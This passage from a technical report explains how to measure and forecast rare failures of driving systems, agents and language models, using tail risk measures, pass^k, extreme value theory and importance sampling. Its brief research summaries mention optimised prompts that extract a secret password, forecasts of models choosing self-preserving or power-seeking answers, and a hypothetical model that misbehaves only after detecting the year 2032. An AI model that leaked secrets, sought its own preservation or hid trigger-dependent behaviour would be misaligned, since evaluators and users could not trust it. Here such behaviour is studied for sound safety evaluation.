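| Two fleets that share one fault and fail together | 8 | 0 | 160 |

The last two rows have the same expected loss. CVaR is higher for the shared fault, as most people would want, whereas VaR falls to zero because the double accident happens in only 4% of months.

### Agents A and B again

In the comparison of two driving agents, A and B had average scores of 90 and 92 out of 100 over 200 episodes, so their mean losses were 10 and 8 points. Only B hit a pedestrian. If the evaluator deducts 400 points for the collision, B's mean loss rises by 400/200 = 2, which cancels its lead. The worst 5% of 200 episodes is 10 episodes, so the same deduction adds 400/10 = 40 to B's CVaR. It adds slightly less if the collision happened in an otherwise good episode, which then pushes another episode out of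 the worst ten. If the ten worst episodes had otherwise cost A an average of 27 points and B an average of 25, B's CVaR would be 65 and A's 27.

B now looks far worse, but the evaluator has learned nothing new about how often it hits pedestrians. If B's true collision rate is 1 in 200, tests of this size would give these results:

| Collisions in 200 episodes | Probability | Added to mean loss | Added to CVaR (worst 5%) |
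|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | 18% | 4 | 80 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 6 or more | 120 or more |

In every row of the table, CVaR is 20 times the mean, so it magnifies the effect of chance as much as the effect of a collision. In 37% of tests there would be no collision, and B would look better than A on both measures.

A tail measure may carry the same information as the mean. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* that this happens when the share of results that are less than perfect is smaller than the tail fraction, τ. The tail then contains all the imperfect results plus some perfect ones, and the CVaR is the mean loss divided by τ. With pass-fail scoring, a 1% failure rate gives a CVaR of 0.2 over the worst 5%, and a 2% rate gives 0.4. Once the failure rate reaches 5%, the CVaR is 1 and cannot rise.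 CVaR therefore adds no information to a pass-fail rate, so an evaluator who wants to use it has to grade severity first.

Even with graded scores, the mean and the CVaR often agree. In *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), three AI judges scored eleven language models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The mean and the CVaR rank the models almost identically, although the paper concludes that averages hide large differences in the worst 5%, or about 45 prompts. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are adjacent in the ranking, swap places, and their CVaRs differ by 8%.

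Löhr and colleagues show how acting on a CVaR estimated from too little data can go wrong. In their simulation, a car can take a longer safe route or a short one through three hazardous spots, which ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. An agent that maximised its average reward always took the short route. An agent that minimised CVaR also drove into the hazards while it had no recorded crashes, because it estimated the crash probability as zero. It avoided them once its data included enough crashes. A third agent also minimised CVaR, but allowed for every crash probability reasonably compatible with the data. It took the safe route throughout and never crashed.

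An evaluator can do something similar for agent A, whose 200 episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 1.5%. At 400 points per collision, that rate would add 400 × 0.015/0.05 = 120 points to A's CVaR, so the estimate of 27 is a poor guide to how bad its tail could be.

### Smaller tails, larger errors

The worst 5% of 200 episodes is ten cases, the worst 1% is two, and the worst 0.5% is a single case, so the estimated CVaR at that level equals the maximum. An evaluator who moves from the worst 5% to the worst 1% needs five times as many episodes to keep the same number of cases in the tail.

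A guarantee can take much more. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give an upper limit on the true CVaR that holds for any distribution of losses with a known maximum, b. For n independent cases and 95% confidence, they first calculate ε = √(ln 20 / 2n), which limits how far the sample's cumulative distribution can lie above the true one. The limit is then

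CVaR_τ ≤ (1 − ε/τ) × (the sample's CVaR over its worst τ − ε) + (ε/τ) × b.

With 200 episodes, ε is 8.7%. That is larger than a 5% tail, so their theorem guarantees only that the CVaR is no higher than b, the worst possible loss. It takes about 600 episodes to get a limit below b for the worst 5%, and about 15,000 for the worst 1%. Even with 2,400 episodes, half the weight in the limit for the worst 5% is still on b. The limit is cautious because it relies on so few assumptions, and an analyst who knows more about the shape of the distribution can calculate a tighter one.

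Heavy tails make the problem worse. For losses with infinite variance, the error limits in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) shrink more slowly than 1/√n as the sample grows, and they widen as the tail fraction falls. Under the Pareto model, CVaR has the same difficulty as the mean. When α is above 1,

CVaR_τ = VaR_τ × α / (α − 1),

which is the formula for the mean with the VaR in place of the smallest loss. Like the mean, the CVaR is infinite when α is 1 or less. Quantiles are easier to estimate, and the error limits for VaR in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) need no assumption about the tail, whereas those for CVaR do. If losses are extremely heavy-tailed, a quantile may therefore be the only tail measure that an evaluator can estimate reliably. It still leaves out the enormous losses that make the tail dangerous, and estimating those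 means extrapolating beyond the data.

The choice of tail fraction can also change which system looks safer. Suppose system C loses 100 points in 5% of cases and nothing otherwise, while system D loses 600 points in 0.5% of cases and nothing otherwise. Over the worst 5%, C's CVaR is 100 and D's is 60. Over the worst 1%, C's is still 100 but D's is 300. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people usually set the fraction for each application, guided by regulation or by comparing several values, but offers no rule for the safety of language models. The fraction is therefore one of the criteria an evaluator should fix before the test. Reporting CVaR at two or three fractions makes it harder to pick a flattering one.

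### Tail-Influence Sampling

When each test run is expensive, an evaluator can try to spend the budget where it will improve the CVaR estimate most. Bourigault and colleagues designed Tail-Influence Sampling for systems that work in steps, such as a language model that answers a question and then reviews its answer several times. It requires an evaluator who can restart the system from any chosen step. The method works as follows:

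1. Query every step equally often in a small pilot.
2. Use the results to model the whole process and estimate its CVaR.
3. For each step, calculate σ, the typical amount by which one result at that step shifts the CVaR estimate.
4. Divide most of the remaining queries among the steps in proportion to σ, and share the rest equally.
5. Discard the pilot and estimate the CVaR from the new queries.

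The expected squared error is approximately the sum of σ²/n over all steps, where n is the number of queries at each step. If two steps have σ values of 1 and 3, splitting 100 queries equally gives 1/50 + 9/50 = 0.20. Using 25 queries on the first step and 75 on the second gives 1/25 + 9/75 = 0.16, the lowest possible value.

The method did well in CliffWalking, a standard simulation in which an agent crosses slippery ground beside a cliff. Its mean squared error was 41% lower than when evaluators divided queries according to how often the agent reached each step, and 76% lower than when they used the same budget for complete runs.

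The method was much less reliable with language models. Bourigault and colleagues tested six models on 50 multiple-choice questions, with up to six calls to the model per question. In the longest runs, the method's error was 38% higher than that of an equal split for one model and 77% higher for another. They trace such failures to the pilot, which can miss a rare but important result at a step, so that the step gets too few of the later queries. In one constructed test, every step had a 1% chance of a bad result. A pilot of 40 queries per step missed the bad result at any given step 67% of the time, and the method's error was more than five times that of an equal split.

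They therefore added a safeguard, which averages the shares from step 4 with shares based on how often the system reaches each step. On the multiple-choice questions, this cut the error to between 6% and 9% of the error from an equal split. On financial questions with six calls each, the safeguarded method's error for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was between 29% and 64% of the error from complete runs, depending on the budget and the review instructions. Complete runs were still better for Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model that gave nearly the same answers every time. Bourigault and colleagues acknowledge that both sets of shares can give too little to the same step. Their method can measure a tail more efficiently once the pilot has found it, but the pilot is unlikely to find a failure that happens once in 10,000 queries.

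### One CVaR over all cases, or one for each case?

AI evaluators can often run the same case many times. They can then pool all the runs and calculate one CVaR, which Löhr and colleagues call the marginal CVaR, or calculate a CVaR for each case and average the results. Averaging the per-case values can hide a group that the system always mishandles.

Suppose a driving test contains 100 equally common types of encounter with a pedestrian, and each collision carries a 100-point penalty. System X always hits the pedestrian in one type, a wheelchair user crossing at night, and never in the other 99. System Y hits the pedestrian in 1% of encounters of every type.

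| Measure | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1 | 1 |
| One CVaR over all runs (worst 5%) | 20 | 20 |
| Average of the CVaRs for each type | 1 | 20 |
| CVaR of the average losses for each type | 20 | 1 |

Averaging the separate CVaRs makes X look 20 times safer than Y, although both hit the same number of people, because the average combines X's terrible result for wheelchair users with 99 perfect results. Löhr and colleagues therefore use the marginal CVaR, in which a large loss counts whether it falls on one group or is spread over many.

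The marginal CVaR does not distinguish X from Y, however. The difference matters because X puts the whole risk on one group of people, and its fault is probably easier to find and repair. To detect this, an evaluator can calculate the average loss for each type and then take the CVaR of those averages, as fairness researchers do. This requires repeated runs of each type, because after a single run of each, both systems would typically show about one collision in 100. It also works only if the evaluator has thought to separate wheelchair users at night from everyone else.

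### Repeated success and worst-of-k

Evaluators of AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) also run each task several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish three measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeded c times in n runs of a task, the standard estimates are

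pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Agents that seem capable can score poorly on pass^k. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts but completed only 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller Alibaba model, completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% on every attempt.

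These figures also show that failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half the tasks all 20 times and averaged about 36% on the others. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them on every run, some runs or none. In Li and colleagues' test, Qwen3.8-27B solved 11% of tasks on every run, 78% on some runs and 11% on none.

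A single run cannot show whether an agent succeeds at a task every time or only sometimes. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks succeeded at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them succeeded every time. Retrying does not always help, because some failures recur. On one class of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts, and the poor performance persisted when they tried again. A high consistency score is therefore not necessarily good. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts both consistent success and consistent failure as consistency, so an agent that always fails would get a perfect score.

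Pass@k is reasonable when someone can check the results and failed attempts do no harm, as when a programmer tests several versions of a program and keeps one that works. It is misleading for refunds and bookings, where a failed attempt may already have changed the wrong customer's record. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts made such changes and then ended with no obvious sign of an error.

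Estimates of pass^k are unstable when k is close to the number of runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. Its estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 0.8⁸, or 17%. The formula is correct on average over many tests, but the estimate from a single test of ten runs can vary widely. Nine successes would give 20%, and ten would give 100%. Even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% on that task.

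More runs also cannot replace more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of an agent's average success rate is

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task) / number of tasks,

and that extra runs reduce only the variance within a task. If an agent always succeeds on half of all tasks and always fails on the other half, a 50-task benchmark has a standard error of 7 percentage points as an estimate of its success on tasks in general, however many times the evaluator runs it.

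For safety, evaluators sometimes report the worst of k attempts instead. If each answer has a probability p of being harmful, the worst of k answers is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.1%, this probability is 1% for ten answers and 63% for 1,000. A worst-of-k result therefore means little unless the evaluator states k. The result is more informative when k matches actual use, although no test comes close to the billions of daily queries that Angell and colleagues describe.

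A maximum has the same weakness. If two identical copies of some driving software run 200 and 2,000 episodes, the worst episode will come from the longer test 10 times out of 11. Comparing the maximums would penalise the developer who tested more. An evaluator can correct for this by calculating what the longer test would have shown with only 200 episodes. If five of the 2,000 episodes had a collision, a random sample of 200 would include at least one about 41% of the time.

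### Which measure to report

For a fleet that makes millions of trips, the report should usually still include the mean harm, because it determines how many people get hurt in total. A system can have a lower CVaR than another and still do more harm overall. If one system causes a loss of 100 in 5% of cases and another causes a loss of 40 in 20% of cases, the second has the lower CVaR over the worst 5% (40 compared with 100). But it does 60% more harm in total. CVaR is the better measure when the aim is to limit severe individual losses, provided that the evaluator has graded severity and the tail contains more than a few failures.

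The evaluator must also decide what counts as one case. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars that average one crash a day, the CVaR for a single car's day is the same whether the cars fail independently or share a fault. But the CVaR for the whole fleet's daily total, taken over the worst 0.1% of days, is about six crashes if the cars fail independently and 1,000 if they share a fault. Anyone worried about shared faults should therefore calculate CVaR for the fleet.

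A quantile is suitable for questions about a threshold, such as the number of injured people that local hospitals can treat in a day. The maximum is suitable for a fixed list of cases that a system must always handle, such as the EU's requirement that a car avoid a pedestrian in plain view, and for showing that a certain failure is possible. Pass^k is suitable for tasks that an agent will repeat many times without anyone checking, though it counts a harmless failure the same as a disastrous one. With any of these measures, the evaluator should also report the number of severe failures and the exposure, because a CVaR of 65 from one collision in 200 episodes is much weaker evidence than the same figure from 100 collisions in 20,000.

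## Estimating unseen failures from near misses

A test with no severe failures may still contain very close calls. Suppose a car passes 500 pedestrians and hits none. A collision count is zero whether the car missed them by five metres or five centimetres. An evaluator who measures all 500 gaps can use them to estimate how often the car would hit a pedestrian.

A near miss is an event that almost became a failure. To estimate unseen failures from near misses, the evaluator scores each case by how close it came to failure, fits a curve to the highest scores, and extends the curve to the point where a failure would occur. Nuclear engineers analyse near misses one at a time with a model of the plant, whereas this method uses many at once. Near misses are far more common than failures, so the evaluator needs much less testing. However, the forecast comes from a part of the curve where there are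 no data.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its main result is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent measurements tends towards a single family of curves, much as their average usually follows a bell curve even when the individual measurements don't.

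One way to use this result is to divide the record into blocks, such as days, and keep only the highest score from each. Analysts call these scores block maxima and fit them with the generalised extreme value distribution:

P(block maximum ≤ z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)),

where μ sets the location of the curve, σ its spread and ξ its shape.

The other way, peaks over a threshold, keeps every score above a high threshold, u. The amounts by which these scores exceed u approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

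P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ is zero.

The shape parameter, ξ, matters most for extrapolation. When ξ is negative, no score can exceed the threshold by more than σ/|ξ|. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, so raising the score by a fixed amount always cuts the probability of exceeding it by the same factor. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and eventually behaves like the Pareto distribution described earlier, with α equal to 1/ξ.

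*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) describes a trade-off in choosing the threshold. A low threshold leaves plenty of scores to fit, but many are not extreme enough for the formula to apply. Raising it makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer scores to estimate σ and ξ from.

Block maxima avoid this choice but waste data, because a day with three close calls contributes only one. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) tried both methods on 4,189 lane changes, recorded over about three hours at each of 29 stretches of road. Peaks over a threshold gave more accurate and reliable estimates. But the estimated crash numbers varied so much that the paper recommends comparing roads by their return levels instead. A return level is the score that a road is expected to exceed once, on average, in a stated period.

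### Near-miss measures in traffic

Traffic researchers commonly use two measures of how close a crash was. Time-to-collision is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. If a car is 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second, its time-to-collision is two seconds. Researchers often treat anything below 1.5 seconds as dangerous. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path 1.2 seconds before the car gets there, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds.

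According to the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), the simple form of time-to-collision suits cars that follow one another, while post-encroachment time suits crossing paths and pedestrians. A more elaborate form of time-to-collision predicts where the outlines of both vehicles will be and finds when they would first overlap. The two forms can differ by about 20% even when a crash is less than 1.5 seconds away.

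The result also depends on how the analyst expects people to react. In *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) compared time-to-collision with two alternatives on simulated trips. The metric that assumes the car will try to avoid a collision gave the most accurate warnings. The one that also assumes nearby vehicles will do the worst thing possible caught the largest share of the moments when a warning was needed. A drive can therefore have many near misses by one measure and few by another. Neither time-to-collision nor post-encroachment time measures severity, since a car can be half a second from a gentle bump in a queue or from a fatal impact.

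### From near misses to crashes

In a crash, time-to-collision reaches zero. Analysts put a minus sign in front of each value so that larger numbers are worse, which makes a crash the extreme end of the near-miss scale. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a crash is an excess of 1.5, and

expected crashes = number of events past the threshold × (1 + 1.5ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Suppose an intersection has 12,000 such events a year and σ is 0.2 seconds. The forecast then depends almost entirely on the shape parameter:

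| Shape, ξ | Chance that an event is a crash | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37% | 45 |
| 0 | 0.055% | 7 |
| −0.1 | about 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| −0.2 | none | 0 |

In the last row, the tail ends at a time-to-collision of 0.5 seconds, so the fitted curve gives crashes a probability of zero. With 100 near misses, the standard error of the estimate of ξ is about 0.1, which is the difference between one row and the next.

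*The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) proposed this use of the theory for right-angle collisions at traffic signals. The method's main attraction was that it needs no crash records, so researchers can use those records to check its forecasts.

Hussain, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, made such a check at three intersections in Queensland, Australia. They filmed traffic on four weekdays from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and software measured how close each car came to hitting the one in front. Each cycle of the traffic lights was one block. They then compared their forecasts with five years of recorded rear-end crashes on the same weekdays, at the same hours and in fair weather:

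| Intersection | Recorded crashes | Forecast | 95% interval of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appleby–Stafford | 6 | 4.7 | 0 to 31.7 |
| Logan–Kessels | 9 | 6.0 | 0 to 29.6 |
| Beaudesert–Granard | 16 | 10.4 | 0 to 30.9 |

The forecasts ranked the intersections correctly, and those based on four days of video came within about a third of a five-year crash count. But all three forecasts were too low, and their intervals are so wide that each includes both zero and about 30 crashes. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* found in a simulation that the method needs a few weeks of observation to produce usable intervals.

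Planners also want crash forecasts for unbuilt roads, where there is no traffic to film. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated the morning rush hour five times at each of five intersections in Leeds, England. An AI model trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic controlled the simulated drivers. When the researchers fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, all five forecasts fell within the 95% intervals of the recorded crash rates. Conventional simulators, in which drivers follow simple rules, gave no usable forecasts.

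Five out of five is weaker evidence than it seems. The recorded rates came from only one to eight crashes per intersection, so their intervals are wide. A forecast of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have scored five out of five, though nobody could have picked that number without crash data. The forecasts also applied rush-hour traffic to every hour of the year, so some errors may have cancelled out.

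The shape parameter was hard to estimate here too. At one intersection, its estimate ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across five repeats of the same hour. When Liu and colleagues pooled the five repeats into a single fit, which should have been more reliable, only three of the five forecasts fell within the intervals. The pooled curve for that intersection ended at a time-to-collision of about 0.2 seconds, which implied that crashes were impossible there, although two had occurred in three years.

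Near misses recorded from inside cars have also given plausible results. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (2017) used a field test of 250,000 kilometres (about 155,000 miles). According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this line of work produced collision forecasts consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a conventional significance test. Kalra and Paddock's minimum for such a test was 1.6 million miles, counting crashes of any kind.

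Forecasts of collisions between automated cars and pedestrians are harder to trust. *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions* used near misses from the United States and Singapore to forecast 2.3 to 3.7 collisions with pedestrians per million kilometres. At that rate, Waymo would have had roughly 1,000 to 1,600 over its 271 million driverless miles, but it reported seven in which a pedestrian was hurt. The cars and roads were different, and some collisions injure nobody, so the comparison doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but applying such a figure to another fleet would be unwise.

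### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model's response to a prompt either contains dangerous instructions or doesn't, so there may seem to be no near misses to measure. However, the same prompt can produce different responses on different attempts. A prompt that gets a refusal 9,999 times in 10,000 is closer to failure than one that always gets a refusal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this probability as their near-miss measure. Their method works as follows:

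1. Draw m test prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in deployment.
2. For each prompt, find p, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. The evaluator can sample many responses or, for a specific sentence, calculate p from the model's own output probabilities.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), where log is the natural logarithm. A higher score means a riskier prompt.
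4. Rank the scores and keep the ten highest. Estimate that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all prompts would score above the one ranked i.
5. Plot the logarithm of that fraction against the score and fit a straight line, log(fraction) = aψ + b.
6. For a deployment of n prompts, find the score that one prompt in n should exceed, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

A straight line in step 5 means the tail is exponential, so the method is peaks over threshold with the shape parameter fixed at zero. It therefore doesn't have to estimate the parameter that made the traffic forecasts so unstable, but its forecast will be wrong if the true tail is not exponential.

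Suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful response, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. A line through those two points gives these forecasts:

| One prompt in | Chance of a harmful response |
|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 0.001% |
| 1,000 (observed) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 8% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 22% |

None of the 1,000 test prompts would be likely to produce a harmful response on a single attempt, but the riskiest of a million prompts would do so about one time in five.

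The same line also gives forecasts of the share of prompts whose risk exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%, and of the chance of at least one harmful response in the whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. With 900 test prompts and a deployment of 90,000, that share rose to 86%.

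The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. If the 72% and the factor of 50 describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A developer would usually prefer a forecast that is too high to one that is too low.

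The method did better in a more realistic test, which counted any response from Claude 3.5 Haiku that included a key term from the instructions. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average (0.17 orders of magnitude). Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions. The forecast probability for the worst instruction was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. They caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does on open-ended tasks.

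All of these tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, but real attackers adapt, and people find new uses for a model after its release. The deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluations, and with only ten scores, one unusual prompt can change the line's slope.

### Why the forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They chose prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The models come from only two families, so the results are not independent, but an unbiased method would still be unlikely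 to forecast too low for all eleven. In one example, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a forecast about 60 times too low for a deployment of 2,050 prompts, only about eight times as many. They picked that example because the error was large.

They divide the forecast error into parts:

forecast − true value = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + a remainder that is often small.

The rank term comes from chance in which prompts are sampled. An evaluator assumes that about one prompt in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores, but that score might have come from a one-in-5,000 prompt. This noise differs between models only in scale. With ten scores and the ranking rule in step 4, it makes forecasts too high on average.

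The curvature term comes from a tail that isn't straight. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than the line beyond the test data, and too high if they level off.

The occupancy term appears when the deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test missed. The line is then fitted only to the common prompts, so the forecast is too low. Schwarzer and Niekum studied this problem in an experiment where users try to extract a secret password from a model. About 0.32% of the prompts were especially strong attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of including at least one. Better curve-fitting cannot help, because the scores of the ordinary prompts may carry no information about the optimised ones.

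### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure its error in predicting the highest scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

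A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, training can raise the risk of ordinary prompts until the forecast matches the risk of the worst ones. In a trial that used the same split throughout and had no protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leaked password rose from about 11% to over 50%. In their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk score.

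With that protection, training cut the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of about eight. These figures come from passwords the model had not seen in training. Ordinary safety training, which simply lowers the risk scores, cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training made leaks much less likely.

The second setting was a simulated grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but training the agent simply to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after a further statistical correction to both forecasts, with a factor of 52 compared with 26.

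The gains on real prompts were smaller. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets. Earlier attempts on these prompts had ruined the model's replies.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The score in the password game covered only the first word or word fragment of a reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

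The remedy is mainly practical for developers, since an outside evaluator usually cannot retrain the model. Even a developer first needs training sets as large as the deployments it wants to forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful for making many forecasts of the same kind from small tests.

### Checking a forecast

An evaluator can first check the fit by changing the threshold. If the generalised Pareto distribution fits the scores above one threshold, it should also fit above any higher one with the same ξ, and the average excess should change linearly as the threshold rises. Liu and colleagues plotted both against the threshold for each fit and chose a threshold where the estimates were steady, such as 1.1 seconds in one case. For a language model, an evaluator can similarly fit the line to the top 10, 20 and 50 scores. If the forecast changes tenfold between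 them, the evaluator should report the whole range. Passing a statistical test of fit is weaker evidence because, as Pérez Mendoza and Godin note, failure to reject the distribution doesn't show that the tail follows it.

An evaluator can check the line more directly with held-out data. Given 10,000 scored prompts, they can fit the line to a random 1,000, forecast the highest score among the other 9,000, and repeat this with many random splits. This check would have shown that the forecasts for the WildChat prompts were too low. However, it tests the line only up to 9,000 prompts, and a deployment of a billion prompts has more than 100,000 times as many.

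Neither check shows whether the near misses share a cause with the real failures. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out that extreme value theory assumes a process smooth enough to extrapolate. A driver who brakes slightly late a thousand times may one day brake too late, and that crash would lie on the same curve as the near misses. But a car whose camera suddenly fails may have had no near misses.

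In the Leeds simulations, near misses at the intersection with the most crashes led to a forecast of about four crashes a year, close to the recorded rate of 2.7. But the simulated cars also crashed into one another 27 times in five simulated hours, equivalent to about 47,000 crashes a year. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of crashes in the data used to train the AI model. Because the model's crashes resulted from its own defects, its near misses could resemble those of human drivers and still underestimate its own crash rate by a factor of about 11,000.

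An evaluator can look for a shared cause by comparing the near misses with recorded failures from the same system or a similar one. If most near misses happen when the car follows too closely but most crashes happen on left turns, the near misses are a poor guide to the crashes. Near misses may also be a poor guide to the most severe failures. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* found near-crashes useful for studying moderate and severe events but called for more work on the most extreme crashes.

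The method doesn't work for a type of failure that is absent from the sample. Hilton's imaginary model, which behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032, could have low scores on every prompt today. By the rule of three, a kind of prompt that is missing from a test of 1,000 could still make up 0.3% of real use, or three million prompts in a billion. The scores on the other prompts may give no information about how the model would respond to those three million, so the evaluator has to find some of them and test them directly.

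## Testing so that rare failures appear

Running more ordinary tests is an inefficient way to observe rare failures directly, rather than extrapolate to them from near misses, because almost every trial passes. Measuring a failure probability p to within a relative error ε takes about 1/(p × ε²) trials, so measuring a probability of one in a million to within about 10% takes 100 million. Only about 100 of those trials would end in failure. If each trial were a one-minute simulated drive, a single computer running in real time would need 190 years to complete them.

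Two methods reduce the amount of testing needed to measure rare failures. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test than in normal use, then corrects the estimated failure rate for the difference. Splitting divides the path to a failure into stages, none of which is very rare once the previous one has been reached.

### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in normal use, and let h(x) be 1 if the system fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is a sum over all situations:

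P(failure) = Σ p(x) × h(x).

Now suppose the test draws situations with different probabilities, q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P(failure) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x).

The ratio in brackets is the weight, w(x). It is less than 1 for situations that the test includes too often and more than 1 for those it includes too rarely. After n trials, the estimated failure rate is

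(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × h(xᵢ).

This is correct on average, provided that the test can produce every situation in which the system might fail.

For example, suppose that one pedestrian crossing in 1,000 is dangerous because the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. An evaluator tests 10,000 crossings and includes the dangerous kind 100 times too often:

| | Share in normal use | Share in the test | Weight | Number tested | Collisions | Weighted collisions |
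|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous crossings | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary crossings | 99.9% | 90% | 1.11 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |

The car hit a pedestrian in 0.2% of the test crossings, 100 times the rate in normal use. The weighted total is 0.2 collisions in 10,000 crossings, or two per 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about a million crossings to produce 20 collisions.

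In theory, the best test would contain only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in normal use. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single trial would give the exact rate. Building this test requires already knowing that rate, so researchers try to approximate the test.

### Splitting

Suppose a car hits the pedestrian in one simulated crossing in a million. Before a collision, the car must come within two metres, then within one metre, and so on. The probability of a collision is therefore a product:

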